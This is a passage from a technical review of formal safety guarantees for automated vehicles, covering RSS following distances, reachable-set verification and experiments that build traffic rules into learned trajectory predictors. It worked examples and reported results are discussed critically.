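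d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Car ahead brakes at up to 6 m/s² | 32.0 m |
| Car ahead brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Car ahead stops instantly | 65.4 m |
| Ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² | 22.0 m |
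| Ego vehicle responds in 0.3 s | 34.1 m |
| Ego vehicle responds in 1 s | 56.5 m |

Assuming that the car ahead brakes at no more than 6 m/s², rather than 8 m/s², shortens the required following distance by more than 8 m. The ego vehicle cannot measure how hard another car can brake. If it follows at the shorter distance of 32.0 m and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², it can hit that car at about 29 km/h in the worst case, where the ego vehicle brakes at only 4 m/s². Braking at 4.8 m/s² would prevent the collision, so a crash is not certain even though the false assumption voids the proof.

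The German motorway formula, which assumes that the ego vehicle can brake at 10 m/s², gives only 7 m at this speed. Both derivations are correct, and nearly all of the difference comes from their input values.

The calculation compares only the two stopping points, so the proof must also rule out a collision before the cars stop. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, shows that this step requires b_min to be smaller than b_max. The car ahead then loses speed faster than the ego vehicle, so once the ego vehicle is faster, it stays faster until it stops. The gap is therefore smallest at either the start or the end.

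Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can fail when the follower has the better brakes. Suppose the ego vehicle can brake at 8 m/s² and follows a loaded truck that can brake at only 4 m/s², again with both at 20 m/s. The formula gives a negative number, so any gap would count as safe. But the truck slows during the ego vehicle's response time, and the gap closes by 0.75 m. The ego vehicle is then 3 m/s faster, and it closes another 1.1 m before its stronger brakes match its speed to the truck's. If the initial gap were 1.5 m, it would hit the truck, even though its calculated stopping point is well behind the truck's. The paper adds a second formula for this case.

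The original proof stated the condition on the brakes, but an engineer who copies the formula can easily miss it. A theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, makes such omissions harder. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that cars following the RSS rule along a lane do not collide. It then converted the verified model into Python code through steps that preserve the proof, so a counterexample found in simulation also points to a fault in the model.

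### From a distance to a driving rule

RSS also prescribes what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the proper response when the gap falls below d. The ego vehicle has the response time ρ to react, after which it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the vehicle has stopped.

The proof is by induction over time. If the gap is safe now, no collision can occur before it becomes unsafe. At that moment the gap equals d, which by construction is enough for the proper response to work. The ego vehicle therefore reaches either a new safe gap or a standstill, and the same argument applies again. The software needs only current positions and speeds and the fixed limits to apply the rule, so it doesn't use a forecast.

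When several cars are nearby, the software calculates a limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration for each car separately and applies the strictest. This keeps the calculation fast, but it works only because the definitions never require contradictory responses. The method would fail if a rule required drivers to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, since the car in front might be braking.

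Sideways motion has its own safe distance. If a car drifts towards its neighbour at 0.5 m/s, and both may accelerate towards each other at 0.2 m/s² for half a second before braking sideways at 0.8 m/s², they need about 0.53 m between them, plus a small margin for normal wobble. A situation is dangerous only when both the lengthwise and the sideways distances are too short, and the one that became too short last determines the response. A car that drifts towards one beside it therefore has to stop drifting, and a car that gets too close behind another has to brake.

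Junctions need priority rules. A car on the main road may drive normally as long as the car on the side road can still stop before entering. Even with priority, the ego vehicle has to respond to a car that is already in its way. For example, if a car is stuck in the junction after its light has turned red, the ego vehicle has to brake for it when there is room, even on green.

### Collisions and blame

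Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car obeying the lengthwise rule never rear-ends the car in front, provided the front car does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. They also prove that no collisions occur if all road users follow the full set of rules. They do not claim that an ego vehicle among human drivers will never be in a crash, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot escape if neighbouring cars steer into it.

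RSS defines a road user as responsible for a collision if it failed to make the proper response. If all road users can see each other, every collision has at least one responsible party. This definition applies only within the model, and courts may assign responsibility differently. Hasuo treats the step from the mathematics to responsibility as an informal argument, because the principles behind it, such as "don't cut in recklessly", have no exact form.

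Blamelessness can also be a weak kind of safety. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss a pedestrian waiting at a crossing where the pedestrian light is red. The vehicle may assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement, so it may pass at normal speed. Suppose it is travelling at 50 km/h and the pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead. With a response time of 0.5 s and emergency braking at 8 m/s², the vehicle still hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h. The collision does not contradict the theorem, because the vehicle complied with every rule.

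In another of their cases, no party to the crash is clearly responsible. The ego vehicle follows a car at the required 40.4 m, and that car swerves at the last moment around a stationary one. The ego vehicle needs 65.4 m to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s², so it hits the stationary car unless it can brake harder or swerve too. Under RSS, it could assume that the car ahead was also keeping a safe distance, but the driver of that car broke this rule and avoided the collision.

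### Who sets the limits

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to choose the parameters. The engineering association IEEE took a step in that direction in April 2022 by publishing IEEE 2846-2022, a standard that lists a minimum set of assumptions about "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour that developers must consider in their safety models. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) uses the example of whether a vehicle should consider that someone could suddenly jump sideways into the road, or only what experience makes it reasonable to expect.

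Developers still have to find values for these assumptions. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024) describes ways to identify values for a given situation and update them as it changes. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) used recorded traffic to set limits for four of the standard's scenarios, choosing limits whose rate of occurrence can be measured. Limits set this way are more defensible than guesses, but they make the proof depend on a statistical claim. If a braking limit covers 99.9% of recorded hard stops, one in a thousand falls outside it. Recordings also show how hard drivers chose to brake, which in ordinary traffic is usually far less than their cars could manage.

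Two vehicles can each satisfy IEEE 2846 and still be unsafe together. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) points out that the standard prescribes neither a conformity test nor the ego vehicle's behaviour. One manufacturer might assume that other cars brake at no more than 6 m/s² and have its car follow at 32 m, while another builds a car that brakes at 8 m/s². The standard, as the paper describes it, would not reveal the conflict.

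RSS closes this gap by forbidding cars to brake harder than b_max in a dangerous situation. But if the limit is 8 m/s² and a driver brakes at 9 m/s² to save a child, that driver becomes responsible for being hit from behind. Koopman and colleagues warn that actually restricting cars' brakes would lengthen stopping distances and cause other crashes. A high limit seems better, though it requires longer following distances.

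### Ice, brakes and excessive caution

The required gap between vehicles can be very large. Koopman and colleagues, whose work Intel (Mobileye's parent company) funded, calculated it for two vehicles at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a response time of half a second. The figures below are for a car ahead that can brake at up to 1 g (9.8 m/s²).

| Braking the ego vehicle can achieve | Required gap |
|---|---|
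| 0.6 to 1.0 g | 40.5 m |
| 0.4 to 0.5 g | 70.3 m |
| 0.1 to 0.3 g | 338.2 m |
| 0.05 to 0.1 g | 695.3 m |

The last row could describe an ego vehicle on ice behind a car on a clear patch. Across all the tested combinations, the gap ranged from 1.4 m to 727 m. A vehicle that always prepared for the worst case would be too cautious to be useful on a dry summer road, but a safety proof that assumed dry asphalt would not apply in winter.

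Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small regions, each with its own limits and its own proof. One region might be a flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 mph, while another covers possible ice patches. The software estimates which region it is in and keeps the distance that region requires. It can also use circumstantial evidence, so that when a ball rolls into the street, it switches to a region in which a child is likely to follow and slows down sharply. This is a sensible compromise, but the proof holds only if the software has picked the right region, which is a matter of probability. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge this, and regard separating the proof from that uncertainty as the benefit of their approach.

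Choosing a region in advance cannot rule out some of their examples. A boulder can fall in front of the car ahead and stop it faster than any brakes could, or the ego vehicle's brakes can fade during an emergency stop. Two cars in the same lane can also have different grip if one has its tyres in a cleared track and the other is slightly to the side, on ice.

In dense traffic, other drivers also move into long gaps. Each car that cuts in leaves the ego vehicle too close again, so it has to brake to open another gap, which may attract the next car. More than a third of the German motorway drivers in highD followed more closely than even a much shorter formal distance allows, so an RSS vehicle with cautious settings would leave unusually long gaps. *Vision Zero* (Mobileye, 2019) proposes varying the braking profile. Its preventive braking system also works for human drivers and keeps the formal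 guarantee as long as everyone complies. Hasuo mentions an extension that shortens the required distance by letting the ego vehicle swerve as well as brake, but the shorter distance then depends on free space to swerve into.

### Reachable sets

RSS needs a separate rule for each type of scene, and Hasuo notes that the number of types is huge. Set-based prediction instead calculates a road user's reachable set, which is every position the road user could occupy at a given time under stated limits on its motion. The ego vehicle then stays out of that set.

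The simplest limit is on acceleration. If a car can brake, speed up or swerve at up to a_max in any direction, then after t seconds it must be inside a circle centred on where it would be at constant velocity. The radius is ½·a_max·t², the furthest that any permitted acceleration could have moved it from that point. To check a whole time interval, the software takes the area covered by the circles for every moment in the interval, then enlarges it to allow for the car's length and width.

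Rizaldi proved an occupancy calculation of this kind correct in a theorem prover. The proof includes the step that replaces curved boundaries with straight lines. It also covers the computer's arithmetic, so rounding errors cannot make an occupancy set too small.

The circles grow quickly. With a_max = 8 m/s², the radius is 4 m after one second, 16 m after two and 36 m after three. An oncoming car on a two-lane road could be in the ego vehicle's lane within a second, so it would be impossible to verify that driving past it is safe. Koschi and Althoff therefore add limits from traffic law and vehicle design in their 2017 tool, SPOT. They assume that a car will not reverse along its lane, exceed the speed limit by more than a set amount, or enter lanes where the law forbids it to drive. These limits reduce how far an oncoming car at 50 km/h could travel along its lane on a road with a strict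 50 km/h limit.

| Time | Acceleration limit only | Also no reversing or speeding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 9.9 to 17.9 m | 9.9 to 13.9 m |
| 2 s | 11.8 to 43.8 m | 12.1 to 27.8 m |
| 3 s | 5.7 to 77.7 m | 12.1 to 41.7 m |

The lane rule matters most because it removes nearly all of the sideways spread. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) explains that such limits exclude behaviour from the sets if the other road user alone would be to blame for a resulting crash. Like RSS, the method aims to prevent accidents that the ego vehicle would cause.

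If a road user breaks one of the limits, the software stops applying that limit to them. Suppose the oncoming car is doing 60 km/h. Under the 50 km/h limit, it could travel at most 41.7 m in three seconds, but at a steady 60 km/h it would travel 50 m. Once the software stops applying the limit, the set of positions the car could reach extends to 86 m and contains the car again.

This repair comes only once a violation has happened or become inevitable. In the earlier stop-sign example, the car could still stop lawfully until 0.7 s before the line, so until then a set built on the assumption that drivers stop leaves the main road free. An ego vehicle at 50 km/h covers less than 10 m in 0.7 s and needs about 19 m to stop, even if it responds in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s². If it is less than 19 m from the crossing point, the corrected set may come too late.

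A predictor could help by dropping the stop-sign limit early, for instance whenever it estimates a 5% chance that the car will run the sign. Because this could only enlarge the set, a false alarm would cause some delay, but a missed warning would not weaken the proof. How much this helped in practice would depend on how well the predictor forecast violations.

### Fail-safe manoeuvres

Reachable sets become a safety system when the vehicle always has a verified way out. Pek and colleagues (2020) developed this as online verification, which checks the planner's output while the vehicle drives. In each cycle:

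1. The planner proposes a path, using any method, including a learned one.
2. The verifier calculates the reachable sets of the other road users and checks that the next short piece of the path stays clear of them.
3. It then looks for a fail-safe manoeuvre that starts at the end of that piece and leads to a safe state, such as a standstill outside the other road users' paths.
4. If it finds one, the vehicle drives the piece. If not, the vehicle carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre it verified in the previous cycle.

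The argument is again an induction, with the fail-safe manoeuvre replacing the proper response. Suppose the ego vehicle wants to turn left across the path of a car that is 60 m away and travelling at 50 km/h, and needs three seconds to clear the junction. If the other car obeys the speed limit, it will take at least 4.3 s to arrive, so the verifier accepts the turn. If the other car is only 40 m away, it could arrive after 2.9 s, so the ego vehicle waits, even if the predictor gives a high probability that the other car will turn off first.

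Verifying the turn at 60 m also depends on legal limits. A car free to accelerate at 8 m/s² could arrive after 2.5 s, so the verifier would reject the manoeuvre. Without such limits, many ordinary turns could not be verified.

Pek and colleagues tested the method on critical urban situations recorded in real traffic. The ego vehicle executed only safe paths, even when its planner ignored other road users. This is strong evidence that safe driving need not depend on accurate forecasts. The recorded road users could not react to the ego vehicle. This limitation matters less here than in most tests because the sets allow for every lawful reaction, but it means the tests could not show how often an overcautious vehicle would annoy or confuse the people around it.

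Hasuo describes a similar arrangement for RSS. A complex controller drives while a safety condition holds. When the condition is about to fail, a simple controller takes over and makes the proper response. Only the switch and the simple controller need a proof. If nobody has written a rule for a scene, the complex controller keeps driving without the safety guarantee.

According to Zhao and colleagues, a 2021 amendment to German law requires automated vehicles to have a system that avoids and reduces damage, with special duties when some damage is unavoidable. A vehicle must therefore be able to tell whether it can still avoid a collision. If it decides too early that it can't, it prepares for an impact it could have prevented, and if it decides too late, it loses time for reducing the harm. Reachable sets are one way to decide this, but a set that is larger than necessary will make some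 avoidable collisions look unavoidable.

### What the proof needs from perception

Both methods start from measured positions and speeds. In the first example, suppose the car ahead is travelling at 18 m/s but the ego vehicle measures 20 m/s. The true safe distance is 45.1 m, but the software accepts 40.4 m. Rizaldi assumes that sensor errors stay within known bounds and enlarges the predicted areas accordingly. This handles a speed that is wrong by 2 m/s, but not a pedestrian whom the perception software has failed to detect, because the verifier only calculates predicted areas for road users in its list.

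Hidden road users are easier to allow for, because the vehicle can determine which areas its sensors cannot see. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues have the vehicle assume that a car may be approaching behind a building, but at no more than a reasonable speed. Without this cap, the vehicle could never pull out of a side road with an obstructed view, because a hidden car could always be coming fast enough to hit it. Koschi and Althoff later extended set-based prediction to undetected road users in a similar way.

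Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use statistics rather than proof to address detection errors. They argue that independent sensing systems, such as cameras and radar, allow developers to reach one fatal error in a billion hours with about 100,000 hours of recorded data. If each of two systems failed once in about 30,000 hours, independently of the other, both would fail together about once in a billion hours. But heavy rain or an unusual object can affect both at once, and the joint failure rate would then be much higher. Even a rigorous proof about braking cannot make the overall safety claim stronger than this estimate.

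### Learned reachable sets

Exact reachable sets take too long to compute for a vehicle that must decide several times a second, and faster approximations are often so large that they make the vehicle hesitant. Fan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator*, train a neural network to do the calculation. They describe a vehicle by six quantities, including position, heading and speed, each with a lower and an upper bound. A conventional program computes many examples of how these bounds change over a short time step, and the network learns to reproduce them. To look further ahead, they feed the network's output back in as its next input.

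Much of the saving comes from describing the sets more simply. The conventional method records how the quantities depend on each other, which takes on the order of 100,000 numbers, whereas separate bounds for six quantities take only 12. Ignoring the dependencies enlarges a set by adding combinations that cannot occur, such as a car that braked hard all the way and still got far. This loses some precision but does not compromise safety.

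The network's errors can make the reachable set too large or too small. If the true set reaches 27.8 m along the lane and the network returns 27.5 m, the verifier may approve a path that passes through the missing 30 cm. Such errors can add up over several steps. Fan and colleagues judge the network by how closely its results match those of the conventional method, and report much higher speed without a substantial loss of accuracy. A close match on average does not prove that each set contains every position the road user could reach, which a safety proof requires. Fan and colleagues also give all vehicles the same mass of 1,500 kg and the same tyre stiffness, so a loaded lorry would need different training data.

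The network could still help sort through candidate paths, with a slower conventional check on the one the planner chooses. The guarantee would then come from the conventional check, and the network would only save time. Leaving out unlikely movements also makes the sets smaller, but it replaces the guarantee with a probability that has to be measured on data.

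## Experiments that put rules into learned predictors

A predictor trained on recorded traffic learns some traffic law without being given any formula, because most recorded drivers obey it. For example, Manas and colleagues note that nearly all drivers stop at red lights, so a learned model will forecast stopping. But this knowledge is only implicit, and *FCUS*, a method for forecasting vehicle paths, starts from the objection that giving a network a map as input doesn't guarantee that it understands the rules.

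Engineers can add an explicit rule to a learned predictor in four ways: they can use it to shape the network during training, to supply one of the network's inputs, to limit the paths the network may return, or to change the probabilities of paths already returned. A rule that acts after training is easier to inspect and replace, but the network producing the paths has not learned it.

### Penalties and logic layers

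The simplest method adds a penalty to the training score. Suppose a recorded car rolled 2 m past a stop line, and the network forecasts that it will stop x metres past the line. If the designer charges λ for every metre past the line, the training procedure minimises

(x − 2)² + λx

which is lowest at x = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the best forecast for this scene is 1.5 m past the line, and with λ = 4 it is exactly at the line. The penalty has pulled the forecast away from what the driver did. In other scenes the same pull may correct a poor forecast, so only a test can show whether the penalty helps overall.

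For a rule written in STL, the natural penalty is the robustness value. Training requires the gradient of this value, which is how much it changes when a forecast position moves slightly. Leung and colleagues showed how to pass gradients through an STL formula. But the value of "always" depends only on the smallest margin. In the earlier example, with gaps of 9, 7, 6 and 5.5 m and a requirement of 5 m, the network would learn nothing from the first three gaps.

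Researchers therefore replace the minimum with a smooth approximation, such as a weighted average in which the smallest margins count most. This can hide a violation. Suppose the last gap is 4.8 m, so the margins are 4, 2, 1 and −0.2 m. The true robustness value is −0.2 m. If each margin m has the weight e^(−m), the weighted average is +0.27 m, which looks like a pass. Steeper weights of e^(−10m) bring the result back to −0.2 m, but then nearly all the gradient comes from the last gap again. Lin and colleagues call a measure sound if its sign always matches whether the requirement holds. *SparseMax-dSTL* (2026) is an attempt to keep a differentiable measure sound.

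A logic layer goes further than a penalty, because it corrects each forecast after the network has made it. Li, Rosman and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Logic Layer for Rule Guided Trajectory Prediction*, take the path from an ordinary predictor and move it in the direction that raises its robustness value:

new path = old path + step size × gradient of the robustness value

The layer repeats this 15 times. It changes the vehicle's speed and steering rather than its positions, because changing positions directly might produce a path that satisfies the rules but that no car could drive. During training, the procedure compares the corrected path with the recorded one and adjusts the thresholds in the rules.

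The experiment used three rules. The path should stay close to the lane centre and to the original forecast, and the car should roughly keep its speed if no stop sign, traffic light or pedestrian crossing lies within a certain distance ahead. These rules are closer to driving habits than to traffic law, so the experiment tests the value of general assumptions more than that of legal rules.

The data came from nuScenes, a set of recordings from Boston and Singapore, with about 25,000 paths for training and 3,000 for validation. The researchers trained the base predictor, froze it, and trained the layer on its output. On the most probable path, the layer lowered the average displacement error by 5.3% and the final error by 6%. The largest average and final errors in the validation set fell by 11% and 27%. These last two figures are less reliable because a maximum can depend on a single scene,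 but large errors were also rarer overall.

The layer made some good forecasts slightly worse by altering accurate paths that narrowly broke its rules. In one scene, a car was about to change lanes, and the layer pulled the forecast back towards the centre of the old lane. Twenty training steps on the recorded path increased the permitted distance from the lane centre from 0.1 m to 1.32 m, which fixed the problem. Like other rules learned from recordings, the new threshold is suitable for prediction but not as an independent standard of good driving.

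### Rule compliance as an input

A network can also receive the robustness values as inputs and learn what they imply. For example, it may learn whether drivers usually brake when they are 3 m short of the legal following distance and still getting closer to the car ahead. The same group took this approach in *Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Using Generative Adversarial Network* (2021) and reported better accuracy without the bias towards lawful behaviour that is the main weakness of a penalty. However, according to *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules* (Gressenbuch and Althoff, 2021), the study used a single formula and did not measure how well the network predicted violations.

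Gressenbuch and Althoff trained networks to predict rule violations rather than paths. From 1.6 seconds of motion, the networks predict whether the vehicle will be violating a given rule at each of the next 20 time steps (four seconds). The inputs include the robustness values of the rule and of each predicate in it, which indicate how close the driver is to a violation and which part of the rule is about to fail.

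The predicates cannot be combined directly because they have different units. The definition of cutting in, for example, compares a sideways distance in metres with a heading angle, and the smaller of 0.5 m and 0.2 radians has no meaning. Gressenbuch and Althoff therefore divide each quantity by a typical range, such as 200 m for distances along the road and 20 m for distances across it. A margin of 10 m along the road then counts the same as 1 m across it, a design choice that the traffic rule does not specify.

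They tested three German motorway rules on highD, the drone recordings that Maierhofer and colleagues also used. They compared the results with those of a conventional method that forecasts the vehicle's path and then checks that path against the rule.

| Rule | Time steps in violation | Direct forecast compared with path-then-check |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 11.47% | Better |
| Obey the speed limit | 36.65% | Equal |
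| Do not brake unnecessarily | 0.02% | Better up to 2.4 s ahead, then worse |

Speeding was the easiest violation to forecast, since a driver who is speeding now will probably still be speeding in four seconds. The advantage on safe distance is more informative. The path predictor's average error was only 0.76 m after four seconds, but an error of that size can put a driver on the wrong side of a threshold. A network trained directly on the threshold avoids some of these mistakes.

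Unnecessary braking was much harder to predict, and the networks could not recognise it more than about two seconds ahead. The rule covers braking with no visible reason, so the traffic may contain no pattern for a network to learn. Violations are also very rare, so Gressenbuch and Althoff discarded compliant examples until violations made up 40% of the training data, although they remain very rare on the road.

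At that violation rate, even a fairly accurate network can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a network detects 90% of violations and raises a false alarm in 1% of compliant time steps. In a million time steps with a violation rate of 0.02%, it detects 180 of the 200 violations and raises 9,998 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its warnings are correct. That may be acceptable if a warning only makes the ego vehicle slow down slightly, but not if it triggers hard braking.

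Gressenbuch and Althoff motivate forecasting violations with the examples of red-light runners and pedestrians who step into the road. The motorway recordings contain neither, so it is unknown how well the method would work for them. Huang, Mair and colleagues also work with motorway rules in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They feed a learned forecast of violations into the planner's cost function, so it directly influences which path the ego vehicle chooses.

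### Constraints at prediction time

A constraint at prediction time applies while the software constructs the path, so changing the rule requires no retraining. *Data-Driven Trajectory Prediction via Probabilistic Modes and Constrained Optimization* (Li, Balaci and colleagues, 2026) applies constraints this way in a system called ProMo-CoOp. The system first sorts the training paths into clusters, such as left turns or driving straight on at a steady speed, and calculates the probability that each path belongs to each cluster. Each cluster later produces one mode of the forecast.

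To forecast a new vehicle's path, ProMo-CoOp blends training paths. For each mode, it chooses a weight wᵢ for every training path i by solving

minimise Σₜ εₜ + Σᵢ wᵢ/(pᵢ + δ)

where εₜ limits how far the blend may deviate from the vehicle's observed position at time t, pᵢ is the probability that path i belongs to the mode, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The forecast is the same blend, continued into the future. The problem is convex, which means that it has no false optima in which a solver could get stuck.

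Suppose two training paths match the observed motion equally well, but one belongs to the "left turn" mode with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.05. Giving all the weight to the first path adds a penalty of about 1.1, while giving it all to the second adds a penalty of 20. The second path would get weight in this mode only if it matched the observed motion far better than the first.

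Because the weights cannot be negative, a blend of training paths can never go outside the range of those paths. If no training vehicle travelled more than 60 m in four seconds, no forecast will either. The researchers cite a theorem that a new path almost certainly falls within this range once the training set is large enough, but they note that it gives no guarantee for a training set of a given size. They also warn that the system may represent unfamiliar behaviour badly. A driver who accelerates through a red light could well be unfamiliar.

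The optional STL terms add further constraints, using a formula that a separate program learns from the data for each cluster. These formulas therefore describe manoeuvres such as turning left, rather than traffic law. Each consists of simple predicates, for instance that the vehicle is at least 5 m to the left of its starting point. A second learned model then generates 500 possible futures and counts how often each predicate holds at each moment.

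If a predicate holds in fewer than half of these futures, the optimisation discourages but does not forbid paths on which it holds. A slack variable γ lets the path exceed the predicate's boundary by γ × (p + δ), where p is the estimated probability that the predicate holds, and the optimisation penalises larger values of γ. Ignoring δ, one unit of slack lets the path exceed the boundary by 45 cm if p is 0.45, but by only 5 cm if p is 0.05. Confident estimates therefore constrain the path more tightly than doubtful ones.

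The test used 7,567 scenes from the CARLA driving simulator, with two seconds of observed motion and a four-second forecast. All scores are for the best of 12 modes.

| Version | Mean squared error | Final error | No mode ends within 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without STL terms | 0.36 m² | 0.65 m | 6% |
| STL terms, true predicate values | 0.20 m² | 0.45 m | 3% |
| STL terms, estimated predicate values | 0.48 m² | 0.68 m | 8% |

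The basic version beat all five other predictors in the comparison, the best of which scored 0.50 m². Adding STL terms with true predicate values improved its forecasts considerably, but those values come from the recorded future, which is not available to a vehicle on the road. A vehicle would have to use estimated values, and with those the STL terms made the forecasts worse.

This may be because the estimates come from a weaker predictor than the one they are meant to correct. When the researchers used the same type of model alone as a predictor, its error was 0.79 m², more than double that of the basic ProMo-CoOp. A constraint adds information only if it is based on something the predictor doesn't already have, which could be a sensor reading of a traffic light.

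The vehicles in these scenes were also driven by CARLA's autopilot. The experiment shows how sensitive the method is to wrong predicates, but not how it copes with human drivers who break rules.

### Reweighting finished forecasts

TraCS, a system by Kohaut and colleagues, leaves the predictor unchanged and adjusts only the probabilities of its six candidate paths. A language model translates rules from plain English into a logic program, and a second language model and a compiler check the result. Under the rule for cyclists, for example, they should not exceed 25 km/h and must use a bike lane within 5 m unless they are at an intersection.

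The logic is probabilistic because the map is uncertain. TraCS shifts the map features at random many times to estimate how likely a position is to lie in the bike lane. Suppose a cyclist is riding slowly enough, a bike lane is certainly within 5 m, and the forecast position has a 70% chance of being in that lane and a 10% chance of being at an intersection. The program adds up the combinations that comply:

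- in the lane and at an intersection: 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07
- in the lane but not at an intersection: 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63
- at an intersection but not in the lane: 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03

The position therefore complies with a probability of 0.73. TraCS calculates this probability for every point on a path and takes the geometric mean, which Kohaut and colleagues chose so that one severe violation would weigh heavily. On a long path, however, one such violation lowers the mean only modestly. If 59 points have a probability of 0.9 and one has 0.01, the mean falls from 0.9 to 0.84. An STL "always" operator would return the lowest value, 0.01.

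TraCS then scales the six scores to add up to 1 and combines them with the network's own probabilities:

new probability ∝ network's probability × (6 × compliance score)^w

The factor of 6 scales an average compliance score to 1, and the exponent w controls how much the rules count. For each scene, a small neural network called the gate estimates a value between 0 and 1 from the two sets of probabilities, the type of road user and the predictor's internal description of the scene. TraCS rounds this value to 0 (ignore the rules) or 1 (apply them fully), using a threshold chosen on separate data.

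One rule is that pedestrians should be on the road only within 5 m of a crossing. Suppose a pedestrian far from any crossing has turned to face the road, and the predictor returns two modes, "stays on the pavement" with 40% probability and "crosses" with 60%. Their compliance scores are 0.8 and 0.2 respectively. The two paths are 4 m apart on average, and the forecast for whichever path the pedestrian takes is exact. The pedestrian then crosses.

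| Gate | Stays | Crosses | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed (w = 0) | 40% | 60% | 1.6 m |
| Open (w = 1) | 73% | 27% | 2.9 m |

When the gate is open, TraCS makes the lawful path the most likely one and cuts the network's original warning by more than half; closing the gate leaves the warning unchanged. During training, the best w for this scene is 0 because it gives the smaller expected error, so the gate should learn to stay closed in similar scenes.

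But the gate has to be set before anyone knows what the pedestrian will do. If the pedestrian had stayed put, opening the gate would have reduced the expected error from 2.4 m to 1.1 m. This gain is as large as the loss when the pedestrian crosses, so with a threshold of 0.5, a well-trained gate opens whenever more than half of such pedestrians stay on the pavement. If 45% of them cross, the gate still opens, and the planner receives a crossing probability of 27%. This happens because the training target measures error in metres, which gives a missed pedestrian no more weight than a false alarm.

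#### Results on Argoverse 2

Kohaut and colleagues tested TraCS with three recent predictors on 24,984 road users from Argoverse 2. The table gives the change in a single-guess score that combines average displacement error with a penalty for low confidence. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Predictor | All road users | Pedestrians | Buses | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeMo | −0.3% | −2.1% | −1.6% | −0.1% |
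| Polaris | −0.3% | −1.4% | −0.6% | −0.2% |
| QCNet | −0.2% | −0.5% | −1.7% | −0.2% |

The gains are statistically significant but tiny, and some categories got worse on other scores. With Polaris, the final-position score rose by 0.7% for buses and 0.3% for cyclists. With QCNet, the best-of-six score rose slightly for buses, cyclists and motorcyclists.

Part of the improvement may also come from higher confidence rather than better forecasts. Raising the chosen path's probability from 25% to 25.4%, without changing the path, lowers the confidence penalty by 0.006, which is about as much as the overall gain. Scores without this penalty stayed within 0.3% of the original predictors' scores. The rules do carry some information, though, because when Kohaut and colleagues shuffled the compliance scores between scenes, all three predictors did worse than without TraCS.

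Applying the rules everywhere, without the gate, also made all three predictors worse, by 0.009 to 0.084 on the same score. With the learned gate, they improved by 0.004 to 0.006. A perfect gate, which knew the outcome of each scene, would have improved them by 0.043 to 0.120, so the learned gate achieved only about 5 to 11% of the possible improvement. Most of the difficulty is in knowing when a rule applies to a particular driver.

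The rules explain some of this, and better ones might produce larger gains. One requires vehicles to keep more than 5 m from other vehicles, which cars in neighbouring lanes or in a queue routinely break. Another limits motorcyclists to 50 km/h on every road. The vocabulary for writing rules includes lanes, markings, crossings and intersections, but not traffic lights or stop signs, so the test does not cover drivers who run them.

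Kohaut and colleagues emphasise the hardest scenes. In the 10% of scenes where each predictor did worst, the average improvement was roughly 9 to 19 times larger than overall. This is encouraging, but any reweighting that sometimes changed the top choice would probably produce some of it, because a replacement for a very bad forecast is likely to be better. The scenes with the largest distance errors are also not necessarily the most dangerous, since a forecast can be 20 m wrong about a car that is driving away.

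Using TraCS in a vehicle would raise two further problems. It scored fewer than two scenes per second in the test, whereas Argoverse 2 samples road users ten times a second. Also, in one version of the test, a gate trained for QCNet made Polaris perform worse, so a developer who replaces the predictor should expect to train and test a new gate.

### Soft and hard constraints

Nearly all of these experiments measure average accuracy on recorded or simulated traffic. They show that rules can make forecasts somewhat more accurate, or at least more plausible, when the rules match how the drivers behave. None of the methods tested guarantees that a forecast is correct, and most do not guarantee that it satisfies the rule.

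Training penalties, slack variables and reweighting are soft constraints, which discourage violations without ruling them out. In ProMo-CoOp, a path may break an STL term if doing so makes it fit the observed motion much better. A larger penalty makes violations rarer, but a large enough improvement in the rest of the objective can still outweigh it. A training penalty is weaker still, because it applies only to the training scenes, and the network may behave differently in a new one. The logic layer at least calculates the robustness value of the path it returns, so the vehicle's software can detect when 15 steps were not enough to satisfy the rules.

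A hard constraint removes every forecast that breaks the rule, which guarantees that the remaining forecasts follow the rule but not that the driver will. A 2019 system by Cho and colleagues comes close to this. As Gressenbuch and Althoff describe it, the system predicts robustness values for a vehicle and eliminates candidate paths that don't match them. Manas and colleagues suggest that where a sign forbids U-turns, a well-informed predictor would give a U-turn a probability of essentially zero, assuming that drivers follow the sign.

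Adding a traffic rule to a predictor can improve its accuracy while making the ego vehicle less safe. Suppose 1,000 cars approach a red light and five run it. Without the rule, a predictor wrongly forecasts that ten of the stopping cars will run the light, and misses two of the five that do run it. Its 12 errors give it an accuracy of 98.8%. A hard constraint that every car stops removes the ten false alarms but makes the predictor miss all five red-light runners. Accuracy rises to 99.5%, but the ego vehicle gets no warning of any of the cars that could hit it.

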